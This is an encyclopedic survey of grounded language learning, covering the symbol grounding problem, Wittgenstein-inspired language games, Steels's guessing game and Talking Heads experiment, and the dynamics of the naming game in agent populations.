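# Language Games and Grounded Language Learning in Artificial Agents

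## The symbol grounding problem and the language-game approach

Researchers in grounded language learning try to have machines learn words from what they perceive and do, and from talking with others about it. One of the field's longest-running programmes began in the mid-1990s with Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Brussels who later also directed Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. Steels and a changing group of collaborators built "language games", scripted exchanges in which two agents (simulated, robotic or human) share a scene, try to talk about something in it, and find out whether they succeeded.

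In *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, Steels (2001) asked how to design a robot that could hold an open-ended, grounded dialogue with an unprepared owner. Pet robots were then reaching the shops, and Steels expected humanoid ones to follow. An unprepared owner will not keep to a list of commands and will use words that the designers never thought of. Because the dialogue is grounded, a robot asked for the red ball must also detect it in the room and carry out the movement that hands it over. The natural-language interfaces of the time, though some were impressive, did not attempt this.

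Attaching the label "red" to a sensor reading would not be enough either. Steels noted that a fire engine, a bottle of wine and a tomato all count as red, although they reflect light quite differently. Expectation, context and language also affect how people sort what they see. A robot's language and perception therefore have to influence each other, and it is not obvious how. Philosophers had been arguing since 1980 over whether a machine's words could mean anything to the machine.

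### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) challenged some researchers' claim that a program able to answer questions about a short story literally understood it. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program from Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

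Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first, then a third batch with rules for handing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

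The reply Searle heard at Yale is the most relevant to robotics. It proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see and limbs to act. Searle answered that this already concedes that understanding depends on causal relations with the outside world and not on symbols alone. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal link, which does not show that every link would fail. This limited objection seems right. Searle's argument is strong against a finished program with a camera added, but much weaker against a system whose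 symbols developed through its interaction with the world from the start.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a system of roughly that second sort. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, and thought his argument applied to neural networks too. Harnad asked only the narrower question of how the symbols inside a system could have meaning of their own, and he thought it could be answered.

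Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by shape, and that someone can interpret systematically as a whole. The problem is that the meanings are in the interpreter's head, as the meanings of a book are. He illustrated this by imagining learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the difficult version, the learner already speaks another language. Every entry leads only to more unknown characters, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. In the other version, the learner has only the dictionary and must learn Chinese as a first language. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that it was the closer parallel to a machine that has only symbols.

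His remedy builds the symbols from the bottom up, on two kinds of representation that are not symbols:

- *Iconic representations* are internal copies of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. Comparing them lets an agent judge how alike two views are.
- *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from whatever one might confuse with them, a horse from a mule or a donkey. They let an agent name what it sees.

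Sensory copies alone are not enough for naming, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Names attached to categories are still only what Harnad called an inert taxonomy until the agent can combine them. An agent that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way can take in the description "zebra = horse & stripes" and, in principle, recognise the first zebra it meets. The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones. Harnad suggested finding the right features with a neural network trained on sensory copies paired with feedback about their names.

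Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls a symbol grounded if the agent has an effective method, such as a pattern recogniser, for deciding whether the symbol's concept fits an object. The robot Shakey already met this definition in the early 1970s. When told to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, it could perceive the scene, plan a route and go. But its programmers had defined "big" and "pyramid" in terms of sensor data beforehand. Machine learning removed the hand-coding, but people still chose the examples and took the words from an existing human language. Steels wanted agents that establish the whole network of words, concepts and recognition methods themselves. This is a severe standard, since even children get their words from adults who choose what to point at, but it explains why so many of his experiments start with agents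 that have no vocabulary.

### What Steels took from Wittgenstein

The term "language game" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The book opens with a picture of language from Augustine's *Confessions*, in which each word names an object and a child learns words by watching adults point and speak. Wittgenstein then describes a language that fits this picture. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein calls such primitive languages "language-games", and also uses the term for language together with the actions it is woven into.

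Even here, pointing and naming do not settle what a word means. With different training, the same pointing would have produced a different understanding of "slab". In the same way, a rod and a lever make up a brake only when the rest of the mechanism is in place. Without it, the lever might be anything. Likewise, "five slabs" may be an order or a report on a pile of stones. Even when the words and tone of voice are the same, the order and the report differ in the part that uttering them plays in the activity.

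Steels used the example of chess, where the meaning of "queen" comes from the piece's role in the game. From it he drew the design principle that the situation narrows down a word's meaning and the outcome corrects it. For example, Mary says "salt" to her neighbour Pierre at dinner. There are few things she could plausibly want at the table, so Pierre has a fair chance of guessing right even if he has never heard the word. If he passes the water instead, both of them can see that something went wrong, and Mary can point to the salt. Steels's guessing game turns this exchange into a procedure for machines, in which a speaker names one object and a listener has to point to it.

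Steels borrows selectively from Wittgenstein, who introduced the builders to show how little of language the naming picture covers, and went on to list joking, thanking, praying and testing a hypothesis among the other games people play. A game of picking out objects in view is still close to the builders' game. Steels's agents also have more internal machinery than Wittgenstein needed, since he denied that the builders' words had the purpose of calling up images. In effect, Steels combined Harnad's approach with Wittgenstein's. The agent needs recognition methods of Harnad's kind to play at all, and success or failure in the game then determines which concepts and words it keeps.

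### Learning words from other words

The distributional hypothesis, a rival idea, also starts from how words are used, but it holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace it to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s.

A simple example with invented counts shows how. Suppose that in a collection of text "mango" appears 8 times near "ripe", 6 times near "peel" and never near "leash". For "banana" the counts are 7, 9 and 0, and for "dog" they are 0, 0 and 9. Each word is then represented by a vector of three numbers. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For mango and banana this gives (56 + 54) / (10 × 11.4), or about 0.96, where 1 would mean the same direction. For mango and dog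 it gives 0. The calculation groups the two fruit words together and separates them from "dog" using only counts from text, without any perception of fruit.

Text-only models, which are language models trained on written text without images, sound or action data, rely on the same principle but do not tabulate counts. The model turns each piece of text into a long vector and estimates which piece comes next. Training repeatedly compares the estimate with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

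The three numbers for "mango" would not help a robot find one in a fruit bowl. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this apparent predicament as Harnad's merry-go-round with numbers in place of symbols, though they argue that some language models can escape it. They also note that a classical program's symbols are arbitrary, whereas patterns of actual usage shape a language model's vectors. Those patterns come from people who had seen and eaten mangoes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues on this basis that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because human authors had already grounded the words. Experiments are then needed to determine how much of that human grounding a model can use.

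Steels did not see the two kinds of learning as opposed. He observed that people use word associations all the time, for example when they tag a photograph of a dog "New York" because somebody took the photograph there. But "use" has a wider sense in Wittgenstein than in distributional learning. A transcript from the building site would contain only a sequence of calls, such as "slab", "block", "slab", "beam". A model trained on it could learn which call tends to follow which, but the transcript would not include the carrying of stones, which Wittgenstein considered part of the language-game.

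### Several things called grounding

The word "grounding" now has too many meanings. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in language technology apply it to any linking of text to data or to something other than text, while cognitive scientists mean the process by which two people establish what they both need to know to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses. One links words to other words, as in the mango example, and another links words to a database of facts. The other three bear directly on robots, and the request for a red ball helps to distinguish them.

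*Reference* is the relation between the word "ball" and actual balls, and Coelho Mollo and Millière take the grounding problem to be about this relation. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects the word to patterns of seeing and acting within the agent, such as the look of a ball or the movement of grasping one. Harnad's solution is of this type. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it does not by itself establish reference, because it connects one internal representation to another and leaves open what makes the sensory one about balls. Harnad saw no difficulty, because the connection is causal and built up through a history of interacting with the objects. But the lamp that lit the ball is also part of that causal history, so something has to single out the ball. A language game may do this, because the speaker's yes or no depends on which object the listener pointed to.

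A robot could recognise balls perfectly and still misjudge why someone mentioned one. "The red ball!" may be a request for the ball or a warning to someone about to step on it. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière group this relation with *common ground*, the things that two speakers have established they both understand. But the relation can exist without common ground, since a speaker may have a definite purpose that the listener never grasps.

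Chandu and colleagues call grounding static when the data determine the common ground in advance, as when a system looks up a weather report for a user. In dynamic grounding, both parties build common ground by asking, clarifying and confirming until they agree on what they are talking about. Most research assumed static grounding, but an unprepared owner with two red balls on the floor needs dynamic grounding to establish with the agent which ball is meant.

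A finding about one of these links is little evidence about the others, and current titles do not always make clear which link a paper studies. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that grounding emerges in the middle layers of language models, where the network gathers information about the surroundings and uses it to predict a word. This is evidence of a link inside the model, but it does not establish whether the word refers to anything, much less whether the model could resolve a misunderstanding with its owner. Language games are appealing partly because a single round involves all four links, since it has an object to refer to, sensors, a purpose, and a check on whether the message was understood.

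### From 1995 to the present

Steels ran the first simulations in 1995, in which agents on a grid made up names for one another and words for directions, and described them in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1996). Steels and Vogt extended the games to physical robots in *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* (1997), and Steels (1998) set out the Talking Heads experiment, in which the players were steerable cameras. By 2001 the team had moved on to AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and was working on a humanoid. The 2008 chapter declared the grounding problem solved, and Steels's *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015) opened a book series whose later volumes cover colour, case grammar and spatial language. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recast the games as a problem for agents that learn by trial and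 reward. By then large neural networks trained on text, and soon on images as well, had become the main approach to language in machines. In *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (2023), Suglia, Konstas and Lemon used Wittgenstein's games to classify the tasks for training and testing models that combine vision with language. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) returns to Harnad's question for language models.

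## The guessing game step by step

In 2001 Steels specified a simplified guessing game in which every utterance is a single word. A word stands for a test that an agent can run on its camera image, such as whether a figure is blue or lies to the left, so "red" can refer to a square in one scene and a triangle in the next. Words do not name individual objects because, as Steels explained in the book on the Talking Heads experiment, people could move the figures or add new ones at any time, and the number of proper names would keep growing.

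Each agent keeps its own lexicon, a list of entries of the form ⟨r, s, k⟩. Here r is the representation (the test), s is the symbol (the word) and k is a score for how well the pairing has worked in that agent's past games. A word may appear in several entries with different tests, and a test may appear with several words. No agent can read another's entries, and there is no master list. One round of the game goes as follows:

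1. *Shared attention.* By pointing, gazing or moving something, the speaker directs the listener to the topic, or at least to a small area that includes it. Both capture an image, and the objects in it form the context.
2. *Choosing a category.* The speaker looks for a category that is true of the topic and false of everything else in the context. If the topic is white and all the other objects on the table are blue, colour will do.
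3. *Choosing a word.* The speaker takes the word with the highest score for that category. If it has no word, it can make one up.
4. *Interpreting and pointing.* The listener looks up the word and applies the stored tests to its own view of the scene. If a test picks out exactly one object, the listener points to it. If two tests pick out different objects, the higher score decides.
5. *Feedback.* The speaker signals whether the listener has pointed to the topic.
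6. *Repair.* If the guess was wrong or the word unknown, the speaker points to the topic. The listener then finds a category that sets this object apart and stores it with the word at a default score, or raises the score if it already has that entry. An agent that cannot find any distinguishing category starts growing new ones.

After a success, each agent raises the score of the entry it used and lowers the scores of the alternatives it could have chosen: the speaker's other words for the same meaning, and the listener's other meanings for the same word. After a wrong guess, each agent lowers only the score of the entry it used.

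In the book, Steels set the step at 0.1 and kept scores between 0 and 1. One of the book's sample lexicons has four words for "dark": "pama" at 0.8, "coba" at 0.3, "zapo" at 0.2 and "bila" at 0.1. It also has "pama" for "large" at 0.5. Suppose both agents have this lexicon and succeed with "pama" for "dark". Both raise that entry to 0.9. Only the speaker cuts "coba", "zapo" and "bila", to 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and only the listener cuts "pama" for "large", to 0.4. Success thus makes an agent more likely to choose the same pairing next time, and across many agents this feedback can move a whole population towards the same words.

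### How an agent makes its distinctions

The agents begin without any categories, so Steels used discrimination trees to produce the ones they need in step 2. Each tree belongs to one sensor channel, which is a single kind of measurement, such as height or the amount of blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent first splits the scale at 0.5. Later it can split either half at its midpoint, then split the quarters, and so on. Each resulting range is a category. The agent stores only the range, though an experimenter may call the lower half of horizontal position "left".

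To describe a topic, the agent sorts the objects in the scene into these ranges and works down each tree until the topic is alone in one. Sometimes no single range is enough. In one simulated game, Steels had an agent look at two triangles, a square and a rectangle. The topic, a low and wide triangle, shared the lower half of the height scale with the square and the upper half of the width scale with the other triangle, so the agent needed both ranges to single it out.

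In another game from the same simulations, the agent had divided only the height and width scales, each once. The topic was a square with a width of 0.317, next to a circle with a width of 0.410 and a smaller square with a width of 0.163. All three objects had widths and heights below 0.5, so the agent found no distinction and the game failed. Dividing the lower half of the width scale at 0.25 would separate the smaller square but leave the topic grouped with the circle. Isolating the topic would take another division at 0.375.

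After a failure, the agent grows its trees by splitting a category it has recently applied or by opening up a channel whose readings have differed between objects. It does not work out which split would have made the game succeed, so the new ranges may not help. More frequent failure leads to more splitting, while pruning speeds up when the agent is doing well. The agent counts how often it has used each category and how often that use succeeded, then cuts away branches with poor records unless a finer category further down the branch is doing well. New categories are protected from pruning for a while, since they would otherwise disappear before a suitable scene came along.

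Steels tested this on computer-generated scenes. A single agent that only had to distinguish the topic from the other objects, without talking, reached 100% success within 500 games. In another run, the scenes at first contained only rectangles of the same grey. The agent grew trees for height, width and area, but none for greyness or for how fully a figure filled the box around it, because those two values never varied. When circles, triangles and other greys appeared, the agent began growing trees for those features too, and success was steady again after about 500 more games.

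Steels called the method selectionist, by analogy with evolution, and contrasted it with both inborn categories and learning from examples. The contrast with learning seems overstated, because the agent changes its categories in response to success and failure, and the 2001 article calls the procedure "a selectionist learning method". The method is still distinctive because nobody gives the agent labelled examples, and because the agent looks for differences within one scene rather than for what all red things have in common.

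Most scenes allow several distinctions, and a listener who has just heard a new word must guess which one the speaker meant. Steels made the guess easier with *saliency*, the gap on a channel between the topic's value and the nearest value among the other objects. In a scene with three rectangles, the topic had a grey reading of 0.97 and the other two had 0.19 and 0.22, so the gap was 0.75. The gap was about half as large on width and 0.03 on horizontal position. If both agents prefer the channel with the largest gap, they will both choose grey here. Two simulated agents that saw each scene identically and used only the most salient channel got close to 100% communicative success (the share of games in which the listener identifies the topic) after 500 games.

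After working out saliency, agents usually stretch the readings so that the lowest in the scene becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A block can then count as large or small depending on the size of the blocks around it. Agents don't stretch the colour channels, because colour categories worked better on the original values.

### A word for a shade of blue

Steels published the readings from one game in the Talking Heads experiment. The speaker saw three figures and had ten readings for each. Six of the ten are enough to follow the game:

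| | Red | Green | Yellow | Blue | Brightness | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Second figure | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Third figure | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Cutting the blue channel at 0.5 doesn't separate the topic from the others, since all three figures fall in the lower half. A second cut at 0.25 leaves only the topic between 0.25 and 0.5, and the speaker used this category. It had three words for it, "Xagadude" with a score of 0.1 and "Nibidesu" and "Tetipi" both at 0, and it said "Xagadude". The listener had never heard the word and had to find a distinction of its own. It had a slightly different image and different trees, but it happened to find the same shade of blue and stored "Xagadude" with that meaning.

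The listener could easily have chosen a different feature. Steels mentions brightness and height as alternatives, and the table shows that yellow would have worked after a single halving of its scale. On these readings, brightness needs four halvings before the topic's 0.28 has a range to itself, from 0.25 to about 0.31. A listener that had already grown its brightness tree that far might well have used it. "Xagadude" would then have meant a shade of blue to one agent and a low level of brightness to the other.

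Neither would notice at first. The speaker only finds out which object the listener points to, and as long as the bluish figure is also the dim one, both will point to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later scene has a bluish figure with a brightness of 0.60 and a red one with a brightness of 0.30. The speaker says "Xagadude" for the bluish figure, and the listener points to the red one. Both lower the score of the entry they used. The speaker then points to the bluish figure, and the listener looks for a category that fits it. If it chooses blue, it has two meanings for the word, and the results of later games will determine which one it favors.

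The book traces such a mismatch through a simulation. In game 9, one agent coined "puxazi" for a square in the upper part of the scene. The square was also the lighter of the two figures, and the other agent stored the word as "light". In game 11, that second agent used "puxazi" for a light rectangle. The rectangle was also higher than its neighbour, so the first agent pointed to it. The game succeeded, and neither agent detected the mismatch.

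The misunderstanding became apparent in game 14. The first agent said "puxazi" for a triangle near the top, but the scene contained two light figures, so the partner could not tell which one it meant. After the first agent pointed to the triangle, the partner looked for a new distinction and chose height, which gave it a second wrong meaning. It could just as well have chosen vertical position, which would have given the two agents a shared meaning. Pointing shows an agent that its meaning differs from its partner's, but the agent may need several more scenes to find out what the partner's meaning is.

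Steels compares the difficulty to one raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined an anthropologist hearing "gavagai" as a white rabbit runs past and wondering whether it means the rabbit, its colour or its direction. The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in the public experiment. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report that the word "bozopite" had two competing meanings, "large in area" and "wide". Wide figures usually have a large area too, so both meanings persisted until enough tall, narrow figures had appeared. The graph of this competition covers 250,000 games.

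### The Talking Heads

The public experiment grew out of a laboratory set-up. *The origins of syntax in visually grounded robotic agents* (Steels, 1998) describes two black-and-white cameras that followed small robots driving around a charging station, or looked at still scenes such as a toy horse, a house and a puppet. For the public version, Steels's group switched to colour cameras on motorised mounts and simplified the scene to coloured paper shapes on a magnetic whiteboard. The simpler scene let observers see what the agents might be talking about and move a shape to test an idea.

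A "head" was a camera with a computer, a loudspeaker and two screens, one showing the camera's view and the other the agent's internal state. The agents were software, and their trees and lexicons travelled over the internet between sites in cities including Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, Amsterdam and Lausanne. Two agents could play only when both were loaded into heads in front of the same board. This let a large population of agents share a few pairs of cameras and exposed each agent to different boards and lighting.

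At each site the system picked two waiting agents at random and assigned their roles. The speaker turned its camera until it found an area with at least two clear shapes, then passed the location to the listener. Their views never matched exactly, because the cameras stood about a metre apart. In one recorded case the speaker chose a small rectangle that the listener had not detected, so the game was lost before the speaker said anything.

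People could also take part through a website, where they launched agents, sent them travelling, played against them and taught them words. Steels and colleagues estimated that close to 300,000 people saw the installations, most of them at a science museum in Paris, and that 10,000 to 15,000 visited the website. Users had launched nearly 6,000 agents by the time of their paper, which covers both the first run and a second in 2000.

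The group's accounts of the first run do not agree. In 2001 Steels reported close to half a million games in three months and a stable core of 300 words, out of thousands that the agents generated. In a fuller account, Steels and colleagues reported 400,000 games in four months, with just under 2,000 agents, 8,000 words, 500 concepts and a core of about 100 words. The book dates the run from 27 June to 3 October 1999, which is fourteen weeks, so "three months" is more accurate. "Close to half a million" may be a generous rounding of 400,000.

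The gap between 300 core words and 100 is too large to come from rounding and most likely reflects different definitions of "core". Steels gave no criterion for the 300, while the other account counts words in frequent use and describes their number falling from an early peak to around a hundred. The lower figures are safer to quote because the 2001 article refers readers to the longer paper, which was then still in press. The eight most central words in that vocabulary meant red, green, blue, bright, left, right, up and down.

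These totals show that the system kept running for months while people interfered and equipment broke down. They are weaker evidence of how well the agents understood one another. Steels and colleagues write that a shared vocabulary allowed successful communication after a few days, but their paper gives no success rate for the run as a whole. The agents also had human help in making up the language. Agents coin words from simple syllables, such as "wabido" or "bimaku", but the paper's example of a word replacing all its competitors for one meaning is "wogglesplat", which a human visitor almost certainly contributed. The evidence that agents can build a vocabulary entirely by themselves comes from the simulations.

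### What the designers supplied

The agents started with no words and no categories, but they had a good deal else. The group programmed in:

- *The script.* Every agent knew the roles and the order of moves, and always cooperated. How agents might come to share such a script was, in the group's view, an open problem.
- *Pointing.* An agent pointed by turning its camera to a shape and zooming in, and the system passed the direction on to its partner.
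- *Segmentation.* Standard vision software divided the image into shapes by grouping patches of similar colour and tracing edges, and it discarded anything too small.
- *Sensor channels.* The same code gave every agent the same kinds of measurement, such as colour, position and size. An agent could only find out which of them were useful.
- *The form of the categories.* All agents grew trees by halving, with the same rules for growth and pruning.
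- *Word forms.* Agents shared a stock of syllables and received each word without error. The loudspeaker was there for the human audience.
- *Memory and scoring.* Each agent could look up words by meaning and meanings by word, and applied the score updates described above.

Steels and colleagues were equally explicit that no agent had access to another's meanings or any model of its partner's mind, and that there was no central control over the vocabulary. The agents did not need identical images or lexicons either.

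Of the supplied parts, pointing was indispensable for getting started. In simulations with 20 agents and 10 meanings, no vocabulary formed while pointing was highly unreliable. One formed after the experimenters made pointing accurate, and it survived a return to the earlier error rate. In the physical installation, however, when a camera was knocked out of line, the false feedback destroyed a vocabulary that was already in use. The paper cites both results in support of pointing but doesn't discuss why an established vocabulary survived in one case and not the other. A misaligned camera may repeat the same mistake game after game, which could do more damage than scattered errors, but the group did not test this.

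The shared trees helped more than the phrase "no prior categories" suggests, because every agent halves the same scales at the same points. The range from 0.25 to 0.5 on the blue channel, for example, is available to all of them before the first game. The agents discover which ranges are useful, but they do not decide where the boundaries lie. Steels and colleagues found that agents could also manage with categories built around typical examples, or with neural networks, but their categories then differed more from one agent to the next, and they had more difficulty agreeing on a vocabulary. They also found that when a scene allowed too many possible meanings, the agents failed to reach a highly coherent vocabulary, even with trees of the same type.

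## How a population settles on shared words

Agents in the guessing game have to work out what a word means and also agree on which word to use. In the *naming game*, two agents talk about a given object and the listener always finds out which object the speaker meant, so they only have to agree on its name. This makes the game simple enough to analyse mathematically, and the analysis shows how a population can come to share a word without anyone coordinating it.

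### The minimal naming game

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, cut the game down to as few rules as they could. Their team of physicists and mathematicians included Steels. Every agent keeps a list of names for one object, and all the lists start empty. In each game two agents meet at random, one as speaker and the other as listener:

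1. The speaker picks one of its names at random, or invents one if it has none.
2. If the listener knows the name, the game succeeds, and both agents delete every other name from their lists.
3. If the listener doesn't know the name, the game fails, and the listener adds it to its list.

Agents delete all rival names after a single success instead of keeping scores. This is an extreme form of the small score changes in Steels's guessing game. The team also assumed that agents never invent the same name twice, so names for different objects cannot conflict with each other, and it is enough to study one object.

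Here is one way the game could go with four agents, A to D, and two made-up names. The last four columns give each agent's list after the game.

| Game | Speaker to listener | Name | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | fepo (new) | failure | fepo | fepo | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | luma (new) | failure | fepo | fepo | luma | luma |
| 3 | B to C | fepo | failure | fepo | fepo | luma, fepo | luma |
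| 4 | D to A | luma | failure | fepo, luma | fepo | luma, fepo | luma |
| 5 | A to C | fepo | success | fepo | fepo | fepo | luma |
| 6 | B to D | fepo | failure | fepo | fepo | fepo | luma, fepo |
| 7 | C to D | fepo | success | fepo | fepo | fepo | fepo |

After game 4, three agents know each name. A then happens to say "fepo". C knows it, so A and C both delete "luma", leaving D as the only agent who knows that name. If A had said "luma" instead, A and C would have deleted "fepo", leaving B as the only agent who knew it.

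Without the deletions, all four agents would eventually know both names. Every game would then succeed, but two agents naming the object would choose the same name only half the time. With 500 names, they would almost never choose the same one. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes the same problem in a colour-naming game for robots. If the robots only invent and adopt words, without strengthening the words that worked or weakening competing ones, their vocabularies become enormous.

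Deletion also gives a popular name a growing advantage. The more agents know a name, the more likely it is to succeed when someone says it. Each success removes every other name from both agents' lists, so both will use that name the next time they speak, unless they learn another first.

Baronchelli and colleagues argued that the population must eventually reach consensus. Whatever names the agents' lists contain, one agent could by chance speak twice to each of the others and use the same name every time. After the first game the listener would know the name, and after the second both agents would have deleted all their other names. In a population of N agents, this run of 2(N − 1) games would leave everyone with the same single name. If the run has probability p, the chance of still having no consensus after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.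 But such a run is extremely unlikely in a large population, so the argument doesn't give a useful estimate of how long agreement takes in practice.

### Why agreement comes suddenly

The team simulated populations of different sizes. With 1,000 agents, the early games are mostly between agents with empty lists, who invent about 500 different names. Most games then fail for a long time. Each failure copies a name onto another agent's list, so the number of stored names keeps rising while the number of different names stays the same. The few successes are mostly between agents who have already met. Eventually the lists overlap enough for successes to offset the failures, and the total number of stored names peaks. Some time later, the success rate climbs steeply to 100%.

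Both the peak in stored names and the number of games needed for consensus grow as N^1.5. A population 100 times larger therefore needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent, and each agent has to remember about ten times as many names at the peak.

The exponent comes from a balance between failures and successes. Suppose each agent knows roughly m names at the peak. With N/2 different names in use, the listener knows the one it hears with a probability of about 2m/N. A failure adds one name to the total, while a success removes about 2m names, nearly everything on the two agents' lists. Most games still fail, so gains and losses balance when (2m/N) × 2m is about 1. This makes m proportional to √N and the total proportional to N × √N, which is N^1.5. The success rate rises as 3t/N² after t games and has to reach about 1/√N at the peak, so the number of games needed to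 reach the peak is also proportional to N^1.5.

The final switch to one name takes only about N^1.25 games. When the population grows 100-fold, the whole process takes 1,000 times as many games but the switch only about 320 times as many, so the switch takes up a smaller share of the run and looks more abrupt. Just before the switch, most agents know the leading name along with various rivals. When a speaker says the leading name, the game usually succeeds and both agents delete the rivals from their lists, which makes the next success more likely. Lists are longer in a larger population, so each success removes more names. The team derived the exponent 1.25 partly from the rules and partly from the distribution of list lengths in the simulations.

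Agreement takes a long time mainly because many names compete. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) reports that when half of N agents start with one name and half with another, the time to consensus grows only as N log N, much more slowly than N^1.5.

How a population reaches consensus also depends on who can talk to whom. In the basic game, any two agents can meet. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) compares this with populations where each agent can meet only certain others. If agents stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, consensus among N agents takes on the order of N³ games. In networks where each agent has few contacts but a short chain of contacts connects any two agents, the number of games grows as about N^1.4, and the memory each agent needs no longer grows with the population.

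### Understanding without a shared language

The minimal game assumes that both agents know which object they are talking about. Once agents have to find the topic in an image, communicative success becomes a separate measure from *conventionality*, which is how often different agents would use the same word for the same topic in the same scene.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, measured both in populations of small neural networks. They had every agent name the topic of a scene, and calculated conventionality as the chance that two agents picked at random used the same word. A word used by u of the N agents adds u(u − 1) / (N(N − 1)) to this chance. If eight of ten agents use one word and the other two share another, conventionality is (56 + 2) / 90, or about 64%.

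The agents play a guessing game in which the speaker picks one of 100 symbols for the topic. Each agent has one network that turns objects into vectors and another that turns symbols into vectors. It uses both networks to speak and to listen, so what it learns in one role changes how it acts in the other. In 2020, *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had called for agents that both speak and listen, but most neural experiments had separate speakers and listeners or used only two agents.

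To choose a symbol, the speaker calculates how similar each symbol's vector is to the vector of each object. It then calculates each symbol's *discrimination score*, which is its similarity to the topic minus its highest similarity to any other object in the scene. Suppose one symbol scores 5 for the topic and 4.5 for a neighbouring object, while another scores 3 for the topic and 0.5 for the neighbour. The first fits the topic better, but the speaker will tend to use the second because its discrimination score is 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the first. Steels's agents likewise looked for categories that distinguished the topic from other objects. The actual model uses a smooth approximation of the highest similarity, so that every object in the scene affects what the agent learns.

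Both agents learn after each game. The speaker becomes more likely to reuse a symbol that succeeded and changes nothing after a failure. The listener is told the topic whether the game succeeded or failed, and adjusts its networks to link the symbol more strongly to that object. The listener's update also includes an *imitation term*, which makes it more likely to use the same symbol when describing a similar topic in a similar scene. Because the probabilities of all the symbols add up to 1, raising one lowers the others. This has much the same effect as deleting rival words in the naming game, but it happens in small steps.

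Toquebiau and colleagues used four sets of images:

- *ColorReference*, with 47,000 scenes of three colour patches
- *ManyNames*, with 25,000 everyday scenes, each with a topic and one other object
- *CelebA*, with 202,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, shown ten at a time
- *MSCOCO*, with 159,000 everyday photographs, also shown ten at a time

For the photographs, the agents received lists of features from vision networks that other researchers had already trained, rather than pixels. The table gives the results for ten agents after two million games, on images held back from training. Each cell shows success, then conventionality, in per cent.

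| | Full model | No imitation term | Fixed speakers and listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReference | 99.1 / 93.2 | 99.5 / 76.5 | 97.4 / 5.8 |
| ManyNames | 99.6 / 94.1 | 99.1 / 53.8 | 97.9 / 1.6 |
| CelebA | 97.4 / 82.7 | 98.6 / 68.4 | 88.5 / 13.8 |
| MSCOCO | 96.5 / 81.9 | 97.9 / 66.5 | 82.6 / 10.1 |

The last column shows a population in which half the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. On CelebA, the listeners picked the right face 88.5% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but two speakers would have used the same symbol for it only 13.8% of the time. Because the speakers never listened, nothing pushed them to adopt each other's words, so each developed its own language and the listeners learned all of them.

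The lower success of the fixed-role populations does not explain the difference in conventionality. When the team trained both kinds of population on CelebA until they reached 95% success, conventionality was 74% with two-way agents and 16% with fixed roles. The fixed-role population also needed about 20 million games to reach that level of success, while the two-way population needed half a million. The imitation term is not the main cause either, since adding it to the fixed-role population raised conventionality only to 18.9%, while two-way agents reached 68.4% without it.

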